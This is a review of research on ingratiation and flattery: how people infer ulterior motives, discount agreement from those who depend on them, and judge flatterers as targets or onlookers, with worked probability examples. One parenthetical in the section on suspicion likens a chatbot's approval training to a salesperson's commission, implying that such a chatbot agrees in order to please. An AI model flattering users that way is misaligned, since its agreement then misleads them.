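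In 2012, Jessica Gasiorek and Howard Giles published a study of inferred motive that drew on college students' experiences of poorly adjusted communication. *The “Dark Side” of CAT* reports that 90% of the students' cases were underaccommodation. Drawing on this and related work, the chapter describes how people infer a motive from behaviour and how that motive affects their evaluation. For example, a patient who cannot follow a doctor's explanation may decide that the doctor misjudged how much the patient knew, or that the doctor wants to seem superior. The patient then judges both the doctor and the explanation partly by that conclusion. People are less critical when they think the poor adjustment was unintentional or a clumsy attempt to help than when they think the speaker meant to hurt them or look down on them. Listeners in the 1976 Montreal experiment were similarly lenient toward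 speakers who had a good excuse for not converging.

In 2015 Gasiorek and Giles suggested that inferred motive also works as a "lens", so that the same behaviour seems less well adjusted to people when they think worse of the motive behind it. The same explanation from a doctor would then sound more obscure to a patient who suspected arrogance. In a 2013 study by Gasiorek, people who attributed a negative motive were also more likely to end the conversation or show their displeasure, and less likely to ignore the problem or play along.

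This evidence applies only indirectly to convergence. It concerns how a kind motive softens the blame for poorly adjusted speech, which is unwelcome to begin with. Convergence is usually pleasant, so an unkind motive would have to spoil something people otherwise like. People may be more or less ready to reject pleasant speech than to excuse unwelcome speech, and these studies cannot show which.

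### Does the motive cause the dislike?

An inferred motive could be the result of someone's opinion of the speaker rather than its cause, as with perceived effort in the 1973 experiment. This problem is most serious when people recall a past conversation, because they already have an opinion of the other person when a researcher asks about motives.

Manusov determined what two of her groups would believe about whether the mirroring was deliberate, so those beliefs could not have come from their opinion of the partner. She did not control what motive they inferred, and a person can mirror someone deliberately out of friendliness, mockery or a wish to sell them something. Bailenson and colleagues controlled how the agent copied people, which affected how many noticed, but they could not assign anyone to notice. Suspicious people may be better at spotting copying and also give strangers lower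 ratings. Wessler and colleagues controlled the amount of copying, and strong copying made people more aware of it. But hearing your last sentence repeated word for word is tiresome whatever the speaker's motive, so strong copying could lower ratings even when people don't infer a bad motive.

*The “Dark Side” of CAT* also describes another study by Gasiorek, from 2015, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on motive for poorly adjusted speech. She asked people to recall a conversation that had gone badly and instructed some of them, chosen at random, to take the other person's perspective. Those people rated the communication as better adjusted, probably because of the instruction. People who said they could see the other person's point of view also inferred kinder motives, but this is a correlation. Thinking differently about a speaker can apparently change how people judge past behaviour,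 but it is uncertain whether this happens because they infer a different motive.

These experiments give the causal claim moderate support. The strongest evidence comes from Manusov and the 1976 Montreal experiment, though none of the researchers told people that a speaker was seeking favour.

### How repetition changes the inferred motive

Most of these studies asked for a judgement after a single encounter. In *The Effects of Accumulated Underaccommodation on Perceptions of Underaccommodative Communication and Speakers*, 179 people tried to find their way on a map in three tasks, using directions that left out necessary information. As the failures accumulated, participants inferred less positive motives. Their inferences about each task contributed to their overall evaluations of the speaker and the directions, both directly and indirectly. An indirect effect could arise, for example,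 if a harsh inference about the first map made a harsh inference about the second more likely, which would then lower the final evaluation.

Repetition should have this effect if careless speakers fail more often than considerate ones. Suppose a listener starts with a 0.2 chance that the speaker doesn't care, and believes that careless speakers give bad directions 80% of the time and considerate ones 30% of the time. The chance that the speaker doesn't care rises to 0.40 after one set of bad directions, 0.64 after two, and 0.83 after three. One failure is only weak evidence of carelessness, but considerate speakers seldom fail three times in a row. (These numbers are invented, like those for Montreal.)

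A listener could reasonably conclude instead that the speaker is just bad at giving directions. Three failures fit inability as well as indifference, and inability is an excuse. The participants became less charitable anyway. Perhaps they thought giving directions was too easy for inability to be plausible, or perhaps they were getting annoyed and so thought worse of both the motive and the speaker. Both explanations remain possible because the experimenters controlled the directions but only measured the motives participants inferred.

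There is less evidence on repeated convergence, and it doesn't show the same steady decline. In *Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry*, Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 204 people by video for ten minutes each. The interviewer repeated the participants' own words during the first five minutes, the last five, the whole interview or none of it. Participants then rated their self-esteem from one to four. The average was 2.77 with early copying and 2.31 with late copying, the only difference that remained significant after statistical correction. Self-esteem was not clearly lower after ten minutes of copying than after none. Hipsz and colleagues suggest that late copying made people feel controlled or watched, but they measured only self-esteem.

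The same arithmetic also predicts the effect of repeated agreement. Suppose the shop owner thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the visitor is a flatterer, that flatterers agree 95% of the time, and that sincere people agree 60% of the time. One agreement raises the chance that the visitor is a flatterer to only 0.28, but five in a row raise it to 0.71. If the visitor then disagrees once, it falls to 0.24. A flatterer can therefore keep suspicion low for a long time by occasionally disagreeing about something minor, such as the colour of a shelf, while still agreeing about the bowls.

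## Edward Jones's experiments on agreeing for advantage

### What ingratiators stand to gain and lose

A decade before the Montreal experiments, Edward Jones was studying why people flatter and agree with those who have power over them, and when doing so works. He and Camille Wortman extended his 1964 account in 1973.

Jones called ingratiation "illicit" because the ingratiator exploits the rules of polite conversation. Tulips (1977), in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, explains this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people in conversation have an unspoken contract to protect each other's dignity. An ingratiator appears to honour the contract but is thinking about a later benefit. A shop owner can hardly object when an ingratiating visitor admires some blue bowls, because ordinary courtesy would sound the same.

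In Jones's account, people decide whether to ingratiate themselves by considering how much they want the benefit, how likely they are to get it, and whether they can justify the attempt to themselves. They also have to consider the cost of failure. Hamilton (1983), in *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*, quotes Jones's warning that a transparent flatterer "loses ground", because the target may respond with hostility, mistrust or avoidance. Let y be the value of the benefit, z the cost of being seen through, and s the chance of success. If we ignore conscience, which Tulips would simply count as another cost, insincere agreement pays on average when

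s × y > (1 − s) × z

Suppose the visitor gains 10 by winning the order and loses 10 if the owner sees through the flattery. Insincere agreement is then worthwhile only if it works more than half the time. If the order is worth 30, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in four. A visitor who badly needs the order may therefore try it even when the owner will probably see through it, so an owner who knows about the need has reason to expect it.

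### The ingratiator's dilemma

Ingratiators face a dilemma because the more they need someone's favour, the more reason they have to agree with that person, and the more suspect their agreement becomes. Fisher (1982), in *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities*, attributes to Jones the view that greater dependence makes ingratiation more likely to backfire. Dependence here means relying on a particular person. A visitor selling bowls to a shop owner depends less on that owner if they could sell them to twenty other shops, even if the order is large.

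In 1965, Jones and Keith Davis explained how the target judges the speaker's motives, as part of a general theory of how people infer intentions from actions. *Factors Determining the Perception of a Helper* (Chung, 1972) describes their reasoning. A compliment, a favour or an expression of agreement can support the target's view of themselves or make them feel obliged to give something back. The speaker is unlikely to be trying to create an obligation if the target controls nothing the speaker wants, but if the target does control something, they have trouble telling an honest compliment from an attempt at ingratiation.

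Jones, Kenneth Gergen and another researcher named Jones found some support for this in a naval training programme in 1963. Trainees received written compliments from people senior or junior to them, and thought the seniors' compliments more sincere than those from juniors, who presumably had more to gain.

Speakers seem to anticipate being suspected of ingratiation. Tulips describes an experiment by Lloyd Stires and Jones in which participants met an interviewer who would give them either a well-paid job as an assistant or a badly paid clerical one. Some participants believed that the interviewer knew about this power, while others believed that the interviewer expected a coin toss to decide. Those who thought the interviewer knew described themselves more modestly, probably because they thought boasting would look like a bid for the better job.

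Hamilton reports a 1965 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which subordinates were more inclined to ingratiate themselves when they were bad at the task or didn't know how their supervisor would judge it. A competent worker who knows the standard can rely on the work instead, so the people most tempted to ingratiate themselves may also be the ones with the most to lose if they are caught.

A compliment can still work, though, when the person giving it obviously depends on the recipient. The communication researcher John Seiter had waitresses at two restaurants in Utah compliment some diners on their choice of dish. Those diners tipped about 18.9% on average, compared with 16.4% for diners who received no compliment. The diners presumably knew that waitresses rely on tips. They may never have thought about the motive, or they may have thought about it and enjoyed the compliment anyway.

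### Five explanations for a pleasant remark

A target who does think about the speaker's motive can arrive at several explanations, only one of which harms the speaker. Fisher lists five that Jones and Wortman discussed, with their likely effects on liking. The last column of the table applies the same explanations to agreement as evidence, which Jones and Wortman were not concerned with.

| What the target concludes | Likely effect on liking | What the agreement is worth as evidence |
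|---|---|---|
| The speaker is manipulating me | Falls below where it started | Little |
| The speaker is like this with everyone | Hardly changes | Little |
| The occasion called for it | Hardly changes | Little |
| The speaker is being untruthful but kind | May rise slightly | Little |
| The speaker means it | Rises | As much as the speaker's judgement is worth |

Believing that the occasion called for the remark is similar to attributing it to outside pressure in the 1976 Montreal experiment. Jones and Wortman likewise expected this belief to make the remark uninformative without making the speaker unpopular. The kind untruth is the most interesting case because it can increase liking without providing evidence. If the visitor praises the blue bowls only to spare the owner's feelings, the owner may like the visitor a little more but still learn nothing about how the bowls will sell.

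### The 1963 experiment on close agreement

Jones, Jones and Gergen also published an experiment in 1963 in which onlookers judged a person who agreed very closely with someone else's opinions. The researchers varied whether the person was dependent, that is, whether an available reward gave them something to gain from being liked. The onlookers judged close agreement less favourably when the person was dependent. Fisher draws the practical lesson that an ingratiator sometimes does better to avoid "servile conformity".

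This design addresses much of what the experiments on language and mirroring left unresolved. The researchers changed the agreeing person's incentive, so the difference in judgement is hard to attribute to the agreement itself.

The experiment is limited evidence for a general penalty. Fisher and Hamilton describe it without giving scores, so their accounts support the direction of the effect but not its size. The judges were onlookers, and a 1968 follow-up by Jones and other colleagues found that onlookers tend to be harder on ingratiators than targets are. An onlooker's opinion of the conformist is also closest to a measure of liking, and doesn't show whether the person who received the agreement became any surer of being right.

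Chung's own results suggest that an ulterior motive does not always make people think less of a speaker. She ran two experiments, one with 96 women and one with 96 men, in which a confederate posing as another participant helped them with a task. Some participants believed that their scores were linked to the helper's, which gave the helper a selfish reason to help, and others believed that they were not. Chung expected participants to like the selfish helper less, as some earlier researchers had found, but they rated the helper favourably in every condition.

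One possible reason is that help is useful whatever the motive, but agreement is not much use if the person would have agreed anyway. It may also matter that when scores are linked, the helper's interest is open and shared. A helper who says nothing misleading and benefits when you benefit has not broken Goffman's unspoken contract. By that reasoning, people would object to ingratiation more because the speaker hides a gain behind apparent goodwill than because the speaker gains.

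### Hamilton's comparison of three tactics

Jones thought that opinion conformity was the best tactic for someone of lower status. Flattery can insult the target by implying that the speaker expected less, and self-praise is easy to spot, but feigned agreement is hard to tell from sincere agreement. Hamilton noticed that nobody had tested this ranking and tested it for a master's thesis at Michigan State University.

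To get realistic conversations, Hamilton offered twelve male students up to half a grade of extra credit if they could make an experimenter like them. An assistant suggested that they agree with the experimenter in one short conversation, flatter him in another and praise themselves in a third. Many of the students found this difficult, and Hamilton used conversations from only two of them. In one conversation, the instructor complained that the course videos talked down to students, and the student agreed that they were for "a lower level". When the instructor then criticised the definitions in the textbook, the student said he agreed with the ones the instructor gave.

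Another 356 students read a short description followed by one of the conversations, and Hamilton analysed the responses of 350. In the version that encouraged ingratiation, the term was nearly over, the student was on the borderline of passing and had few scruples, and the professor was known to favour students he liked and was slow to see through people. In the other version, the term had begun recently, the student was passing comfortably and had high principles, and the professor was perceptive and had failed students who sought special treatment.

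The readers rated the conversation's coherence on seven scales, such as logical to illogical and effective to ineffective. Totals could range from 7 to 49, with a midpoint of 28.

| Tactic | Setting that did not invite ingratiation | Setting that invited it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 24.04 | 26.23 |
| Opinion conformity | 21.68 | 22.25 |
| Flattery | 18.17 | 20.11 |

Self-praise came first in both settings, contrary to Jones's ranking. Hamilton suggests that the agreement was too blatant, because both students had just expressed opinions and then reversed them to match the instructor's. Milder agreement might have seemed sincere. Jones had argued that a change of mind can especially please a target, who may take it as a sign of respect for their opinion. But a reader of the transcript is more likely to notice how quickly the student gave way.

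The comparison between agreement and flattery is less clear than it looks in the table, because the flatterers also agreed a good deal. In a separate check, students rated the flattering conversations 3.81 out of five for flattery and 3.68 for agreeableness, which is not a significant difference.

The setting had a small effect. Conversations averaged 22.92 when the description invited ingratiation and 21.21 when it did not, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hamilton changed nine things at once, including the student's honesty, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of dependence. The difference still suggests that readers use background information to work out what a speaker is doing, and that ingratiating talk makes more sense to them when the speaker has a reason for it.

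A reader might understand why the borderline student would agree for advantage, find it perfectly logical, and think less of him for that reason. We can therefore learn from Hamilton's scores about the first step in Jones's account, recognising a motive, but very little about the penalty that might follow.

### Suspicion without proof

A speaker's circumstances can make people suspect ingratiation, but they rarely know for certain. The psychologists Steven Fein and James Hilton studied this kind of suspicion in the 1990s.

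In a 1990 paper with Dale Miller, they asked people to judge a student's real opinion from an essay. Participants who learned that the student had been assigned his position still tended to assume that he believed it, although the assignment was enough to explain the essay. Others learned that he had chosen his position, but that it matched the strong views of a professor who would be evaluating him. These participants were more cautious about inferring what he believed.

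This difference is surprising. By the logic of discounting, an assigned essay should be less informative than one written by choice with a possible ulterior motive, because the assigned writer had no choice. Yet participants discounted more when they were suspicious. Thinking about a hidden motive may make people consider several explanations at once, while an openly stated assignment may not prompt them to look further.

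In 1994 Fein and Hilton published three studies showing that suspicion can also make people think worse of someone, even when they are not convinced that an ulterior motive affected the person's behaviour. Participants became suspicious because of the circumstances, not because of the behaviour they were judging. Suspicion was particularly likely to lower their opinion of the person when they believed that the person's actions or motives could affect them.

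Suspicion can therefore have two effects. People may withhold a favourable conclusion, or they may draw an unfavourable one before they have established that there is anything to object to. The shop owner might do either after hearing that the visitor works on commission, even if the visitor really does like blue bowls. (Approval training is similar background information about a chatbot, since users learn of it from somewhere other than the reply they are reading.)

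### What a possible pleaser's approval is worth

A worked example helps to separate these effects. Suppose the shop owner has a plan that is as likely to be good as bad and shows it to someone. An independent judge would approve 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. If this judge approves, the chance that the plan is good becomes

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) = 0.73

A pleaser would approve 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. Their approval raises the chance only to

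0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

Now suppose the owner cannot tell which kind of person is speaking and thinks each equally likely. On average, such a speaker approves 87.5% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, so approval raises the chance to

0.875 / (0.875 + 0.60) = 0.59

Approval makes the plan look slightly better, but it also raises the chance that the speaker is a pleaser from 50% to 63%. The answer is therefore lower than 62%, the midpoint between 73% and 51%.

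Suspecting that a speaker wants to please removes most of the value of their praise but hardly any of the value of their criticism. Disapproval lowers the chance that the plan is good to 22% when it comes from an independent judge, and to 24% when it comes from someone who may be either independent or a pleaser. The difference is small because pleasers seldom disapprove, so someone who does is probably independent.

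(These figures are invented, and a real owner would have to guess at them. The pattern holds as long as pleasers approve of most plans, good or bad.)

This explains why suspected agreement loses value as evidence, without assuming that the owner resents it. It also implies that approval from a known pleaser, though worth almost nothing as evidence, should never count against the plan, because even a pleaser is slightly more likely to approve a good plan than a bad one.

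The calculation does not explain dislike. An aunt might praise nearly everything the owner does, approving 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. Her approval is exactly as informative as the salesperson's, yet the owner may be fond of her and resent the salesperson. The difference comes from what the owner thinks each of them wants, which the percentages don't measure.

Something beyond lost evidence must therefore cause the drop in liking. Fein and Hilton found that suspicion was more damaging when people thought the person could affect them, which fits the idea that people are protecting themselves from exploitation. Dislike also gives flatterers something to lose. If targets merely ignored insincere agreement, z in the earlier formula would be zero, and ingratiation would be worth trying however small the chance of success. That dislike might be useful in this way doesn't prove that this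 is why people feel it.

### What protects a speaker who agrees

Sincere people sometimes agree with those they depend on, and they then face the same suspicion as ingratiators. Three things can reduce this suspicion, but they differ in how well they preserve liking for the person who agrees and the value of the agreement as evidence.

Occasional disagreement makes a person's later approval more credible. Suppose the speaker in the example has already rejected one of the owner's plans. The chance that they are a pleaser falls from 50% to 14%, and if they approve of the next plan, the chance that it is good rises to 68% instead of 59%. Ingratiators can disagree about trifles as cover, so the owner should give more credit for disagreement that risked something, such as advising against a large order, than for a quibble about the price tags.

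A speaker can also give an opinion before knowing the listener's. If the owner asks which colour will sell best without revealing a preference, a pleaser does not know which answer will please and may have to judge honestly. If the pleaser's judgement is as good as the independent judge's, a match with the owner's view is just as informative, even when the owner knows that the speaker likes to please. This works less well if the speaker can guess the preference, perhaps from a shop window full of blue bowls.

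The reverse order may be best for getting the owner to like the visitor. If Jones was right that targets enjoy winning someone over, the owner will be most pleased by a visitor who first prefers green and then comes round to blue. But that visitor changed their mind after hearing what the owner wanted, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an answer given beforehand, unless they can point to a good argument that persuaded them.

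The last protection is having nothing to gain. If the owner puts the chance of a pleaser at only 10%, approval raises the chance that the plan is good to 69%, close to the figure for an independent judge. The naval trainees who found seniors' compliments more sincere seem to have reasoned this way. But seniority is an imperfect guide, because people with power also want to be liked. Tulips reports that, in the same programme, seniors asked to establish a compatible relationship with a junior became more modest about themselves, mainly on points that had little to do with their rank.

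Having nothing to gain also helps a speaker's reputation more than it adds to the value of their agreement. The speaker is probably not manipulating anyone, so listeners can go on liking them, but they may still be agreeing out of kindness. The aunt has nothing to sell, but she may have praised the bowls to be kind, so the owner would be unwise to order another hundred because of what she said.

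## How flattery looks to its target and to onlookers

An assistant unpacking crates at the back of the shop hears the visitor praise the blue bowls. None of the compliments are for the assistant, who may also find out, as the owner never will, how the visitor speaks to people who don't place orders.

### Pleasant to superiors, unpleasant to subordinates

The strongest evidence that ingratiation can make people dislike a speaker comes from comparing how the speaker treats people of different rank. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports five experiments on how people judge someone whose behaviour depends on the other person's rank. In the first two, participants judged someone who was likeable towards superiors but dislikeable towards subordinates as slimy and extremely dislikeable.

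This is harsher than a simple average of the good and the bad, in which kindness to superiors would have made up for some of the unkindness to subordinates. The third experiment suggests that likeable behaviour towards superiors made people suspect an ulterior motive, and that dislikeable behaviour towards subordinates confirmed the suspicion, so the kindness stopped counting in the person's favour.

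In the fourth experiment, Vonk looked for signs that people have a ready-made idea, or schema, of a slimy person, which might lead them to fill in details they had not observed. Participants wrongly thought the person had been more likeable towards superiors, an error called an illusory correlation. Someone who treats everyone alike could therefore still get a reputation for flattering the boss.

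In the fifth experiment, people spotted the pattern, which Vonk calls "licking upward-kicking downward", without prompting, and how much time they had to process the information made no difference. So the slime effect probably doesn't depend on careful reasoning about motives.

It is less obvious why kindness to a superior should make matters worse. Suppose an onlooker thinks that 80% of people are generally pleasant, 10% are unpleasant to everyone and 10% are slimy. The onlooker also expects pleasant people to be rude to a given subordinate 10% of the time, unpleasant people 80% and slimy people 90%. After seeing someone be rude to a subordinate, the onlooker should put the chance that the person is slimy at 36%.

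Now suppose the same person was also charming to a manager, and that pleasant people are charming to managers 90% of the time, slimy people 95% and unpleasant people 20%. (These numbers are invented too.) The chance that the person is slimy rises to 49%. But the chance that they are generally pleasant also rises, from 32% to 41%, and the chance that they are unpleasant to everyone falls from 32% to 9%. So the charm should lower the onlooker's opinion only if the onlooker thinks being slimy is much worse than being unpleasant to everyone.

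People may well assume that someone who could accommodate others but doesn't has chosen not to. In Montreal, an English Canadian who spoke good French had no excuse for sticking to English. Likewise, someone who charms a manager clearly knows how to be pleasant, so onlookers can't blame their rudeness to a junior on clumsiness or a gruff temperament.

In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, Vonk (1999) asked 129 people to judge 20 individual behaviours towards either a superior or a subordinate. They rated likeable behaviour more moderately when a superior received it, apparently because it might be ingratiation. They judged moderately unpleasant behaviour more harshly when a subordinate received it. They gave extremely unpleasant behaviour a low rating whoever received it, presumably because its meaning was clear.

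Together, the two papers suggest that onlookers give a person less credit for being nice to the boss than for being nice to a junior, but strongly dislike the person when they also see them treat a junior badly. Some of that dislike must be a reaction to the bad treatment itself, so it is hard to infer from the slime effect how onlookers would judge a flatterer who is polite to everybody.

### Why targets judge flatterers more kindly

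All of this concerns onlookers. Jones's 1968 follow-up found that targets are kinder to an ingratiator, and Vonk returned to the difference in 2002. Cavazza and Guidetti write in *Captatio Benevolentiae* that onlookers question a flatterer's sincerity and rate the flatterer less favourably than the target does, a pattern also found in research on salespeople. Flatterers may also gain trust. Rogers, Sezer and Klein, in *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023), cite Vonk's 2002 paper as evidence that flatterers gain credibility.

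Vonk's explanation in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* is that people like to think well of themselves, and a compliment helps them do so if they believe the speaker meant it. An onlooker gains nothing from believing a compliment to someone else. In *Ingratiation*, she connects this with what Jones called the "autistic conspiracy", a dated phrase for an arrangement that suits both sides. The flatterer wants something and the target enjoys the praise, so neither has much reason to look at the conversation critically.

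There are at least two other possible explanations. Praise could put targets in a good mood, which might make them kinder judges of anyone. Or targets could be too busy keeping up their side of the conversation to think about motives, while onlookers only have to watch.

Job interviews give some evidence about attention, because sometimes the interviewer rates the candidate and sometimes an observer does. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, pooled results from 18 articles on impression management, or trying to control what others think of you. They considered the argument that interviewers, being busy, might let the candidate's tactics influence their ratings more than observers would, and the opposite argument that interviewers, as active listeners, might be better than passive observers at filtering the tactics out.

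The results better fit the guess that a busy interviewer would be swayed more than an observer. The correlation between candidates' use of tactics and their ratings was 0.27 when the interviewer gave the rating, but only 0.11 when an observer did, which was not significant. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.09 for tactics aimed at the interviewer, such as flattery and agreement, and 0.30 and 0.13 for self-promotion and similar tactics.

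Interviewers and observers differed over self-promotion as well as flattery. Vanity alone would not explain this, because a candidate who boasts is not complimenting the interviewer. Attention therefore probably plays some part. The evidence is thin, though, because each of the observers' figures for a type of tactic comes from only four samples. For self-promotion, the plausible range runs from −0.19 to 0.46.

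Observers gave slightly higher ratings to candidates who used more flattery and agreement (a correlation of 0.09). They rewarded these tactics less than interviewers did, but on average they did not punish them.

### Flattery that readers see through

Targets can also recognise flattery and still respond to it. In research published in 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave participants an advertisement for a new department store that praised their sense of style. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, the participants overwhelmingly recognised it as flattery meant to sell them clothes. HKUST, the Hong Kong university where the research took place, says that 55 students in one of the studies read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional store.

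Chan and Sengupta measured the students' instant reaction to the store (the implicit attitude) and their more considered opinion (the explicit attitude), then asked about attitudes and shopping intentions again three days later. The implicit attitude was more favourable than the explicit one, and it better predicted whether students expected to shop at the store or join its club. According to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, this effect persists even when a person has "consciously corrected for it".

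A gap between the two attitudes does not by itself prove that the flattery worked, because people might react more warmly to any leaflet at first than they do on reflection. Another of the experiments makes that explanation less likely. Some participants wrote about an aspect of their personality they would like to change, and others about a trait they valued. Self-criticism strengthened the effect of flattery on the implicit attitude, and self-affirmation weakened it. This fits Vonk's idea that people welcome praise because it improves their opinion of themselves. Attention is a less natural explanation, since writing about a fault does not make someone busier when they read a leaflet.

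A reader who dismisses a leaflet's compliment has no reason to become surer of their own taste, but can still end up feeling warmer towards the store. The leaflet also gives the same compliment to everyone who picks it up, which by Jones and Wortman's reasoning should hardly have made people like the store more. They apparently did anyway, although Chan and Sengupta measured what people intended to do, not what they bought.

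### How much flattery gains on average

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger positive effect on liking. A supervisor who gets a lot of compliments from an employee may therefore like the employee more but think only slightly better of their work.

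*Political Skills which Increase Income*, a guide for people who want to earn more to give to charity, lists average values of Cohen's d from the 69 studies that Gordon analysed. Cohen's d is the difference between the average judgements with and without the tactic, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely judgements vary). The last column of the table converts each value into the chance that a randomly chosen person who experienced the tactic would make a more favourable judgement than a randomly chosen person who did not, if judgements follow a bell curve.

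| Tactic | Cohen's d | Chance of the more favourable judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Modesty | 0.77 | 71% |
| Flattery | 0.31 | 59% |
| Opinion conformity | 0.23 | 56% |
| Doing favours | 0.05 | 51% |
| Self-promotion | −0.17 | 45% |

Flattery and agreement both score only a little above the 50% expected of a tactic with no effect. Flattery did better than agreement, contrary to Jones's ranking. According to the guide, flattery's lead was especially large when the target was a superior, but agreement came close between equals. The guide's figures don't separate liking from performance, or targets from onlookers, though Gordon found that both distinctions mattered.

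Ingratiation was also less effective when it was transparent to the target, but according to the guide people generally still appreciated it. The average effect was much larger in laboratories than in real workplaces, where it was negative. A commenter on the guide points out that the setting was no longer a significant predictor once Gordon's analysis allowed for transparency. That makes sense, because colleagues know how a person normally behaves and will notice a sudden interest in the boss.

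A 2003 meta-analysis by Higgins, Judge and Ferris conflicts with the negative average in workplaces, which makes that average weaker evidence for a penalty. Peck and Levashina report that the meta-analysis found positive correlations between ingratiation and work outcomes, of 0.33 in the laboratory and 0.21 in the field. Its outcomes differed from those behind the negative average, since it combined ratings with measures of career success. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a workplace. Employees who already get on well with a supervisor may compliment them more, which would make compliments look more effective than they are.

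### Powerful people who discount praise

People in power receive a lot of praise and may enjoy it, but they also know that others depend on them. *Poisoned Praise* (Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith, 2018) tested how power affects people's responses to praise. In the first experiment, 121 students wrote about how their personality resembled a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, and then received warm praise from a fictitious partner. Some students believed they were the boss, who would evaluate the partner and control raffle money and bonus research credits. Others believed the partner was the boss, or that they were equals.

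The students then rated possible reasons for the praise. Some were their own qualities, such as creativity, and others were external, such as the partner's wish to be liked. Kunstman and colleagues measured how much each student discounted the praise by subtracting the score for the student's own qualities from the score for external reasons. Bosses discounted it more than subordinates or equals did, and the students' roles accounted for about 13% of the variation in discounting.

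This comes closer than most research on flattery to measuring how much praise counts as evidence, because a student who attributes praise to the partner's motives learns little from it about their own creativity. The effect on liking was much weaker. Bosses credited the partner with good qualities about as much as the other students did. They rated the partner somewhat higher on bad qualities, such as being fake, but the overall effect of role on those ratings fell just short of significance. Students who discounted the praise more did tend to see more bad qualities in the partner.

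(The researchers left out 13 other students who had worked out that the partner was fictitious. Those students may have been the most suspicious of all, so the sample could make people look a little more trusting than they are.)

A second experiment compared praise with neutral feedback. Powerful people again discounted feedback more than others did, but discounting led to a worse opinion of the partner only when the feedback was positive. This makes more sense if they resented what looked like an attempt to win them over, which neutral feedback is less likely to resemble. If they merely disregarded what others think, the kind of feedback should not have mattered.

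Kunstman and colleagues also describe experiments on favours, published in 2012 by Ena Inesi and others. Powerful people were more cynical about generous acts than people in equal relationships, and this cynicism reduced their trust, gratitude and commitment to the relationship.

These results limit Vonk's observation that targets are less suspicious than onlookers. Targets who have just learned that they control the other person's rewards can easily see a motive for flattery. Gordon's finding that flattery works on superiors is compatible with this, because a manager can doubt that a compliment is true and still like the employee for it.

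### How the flattered person looks

Onlookers also judge the target, especially if the flattery seems to have worked. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 105 professionals in Singapore and found that 69% had seen a colleague flatter their leader. Of those, 39% thought the leader did not realise the compliments were a bid for favours.

In the first main study, 181 academics read about a PhD student who flattered a senior professor at a conference and asked for help with a job application. In the next, 164 people prepared a presentation in competition with someone else. They read a transcript in which the competitor, who was fictitious, told the experimenter "You must be really smart!" and asked for tips. In both studies, the researchers varied whether the flattered person granted or refused the favour.

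| Judgement | Professor helped | Professor refused | Experimenter helped | Experimenter refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | 2.44 | 1.91 | 2.69 | 1.89 |
| Competence | +0.07 | +0.41 | 4.80 | 4.87 |
| Warmth | +1.02 | −0.49 | 5.11 | 4.58 |
| Fairness of academia or the laboratory | 3.17 | 3.89 | 4.10 | 5.17 |

The scales run from 1 to 7, except that the academics rated how their opinion of the professor's competence and warmth would change, from −3 to +3. Those who read that the professor had helped thought the professor more naive, but their opinion of the professor's competence hardly changed. The competence ratings differed because a professor who refused seemed more competent than before. At least in this study, a professor who gave in to flattery mainly missed a chance to look shrewd.

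People who saw the experimenter give tips to the competitor were less willing to take part in another study with that experimenter than people who saw the experimenter refuse (4.98 versus 5.83 out of seven). They had a personal reason to mind, since the tips could have cost them a $10 bonus. But perceived naivety still explained part of the difference after Rogers and colleagues controlled for how fair people thought the experimenter was.

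A larger study of 802 working people compared flattery with other routes to a favour. Participants imagined their own leader receiving a request for a recommendation from a flatterer, a nephew, a well-qualified colleague or someone who simply asked. Granting the flatterer's request made the leader look considerably more naive, but granting the nephew's or the qualified colleague's did not. Helping either the flatterer or the nephew made the leader seem less competent. Onlookers evidently thought both favours were bad decisions, but assumed that a leader who helped a nephew had not been fooled.

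An unfamiliar person who grants a flatterer's request at least seems warm, as the professor and the experimenter did. But when 124 business students described their own supervisors, those who rewarded flattery more came across as more naive and less competent, and no warmer. It made no difference whether the students described a single incident or a habit.

The assistant at the back of the shop may therefore conclude that the visitor is slimy and the owner is gullible. The second opinion assumes that the owner took the praise at face value, but the owner may have seen through it and ordered the bowls because they were cheap.

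### When onlookers object

Onlookers do not always mind flattery. Cavazza and Guidetti had 63 Italian students read a speech by a candidate for student representative. One version complimented students in the reader's own department, another complimented philosophy students, and a third had no compliment. The candidate got his highest ratings from students whose own department he praised, and his lowest from those who read no compliment. Ratings from the onlookers, who read the praise of philosophy students, fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group's. The onlookers were also no more suspicious of his motives.

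This experiment was small, and the onlookers were students, like the people the candidate praised. Cavazza and Guidetti therefore ran a second one, in which a candidate for political office addressed either students or farmers. Praise again improved ratings of the candidate among both onlookers and the people he praised. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that people see in a speaker the goodness he attributes to others, so a politician who praises farmers seems nice. It may also matter that people expect candidates to compliment their audience, and that this candidate was not unpleasant to anyone.

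When onlookers do object to flattery, they may be envious rather than suspicious of the speaker's motive. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) studied people who saw someone else receive a compliment that appeared sincere. These onlookers reacted negatively at first, which the researchers attribute to envy, though they could approve of the compliment on reflection. Envy could even lead them to act as the flatterer wished, perhaps because they wanted a compliment too. Some of the difference between targets' and onlookers' reactions may therefore come from envy that researchers have mistaken for suspicion.

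The case for a penalty is strongest when onlookers can see that someone's kindness depends on the other person's status. When flattery is merely obvious, it more often becomes less effective than backfires, though Gordon's workplace results may be an exception. Targets are the least likely to penalize flattery, unless something reminds them that the flatterer depends on them.

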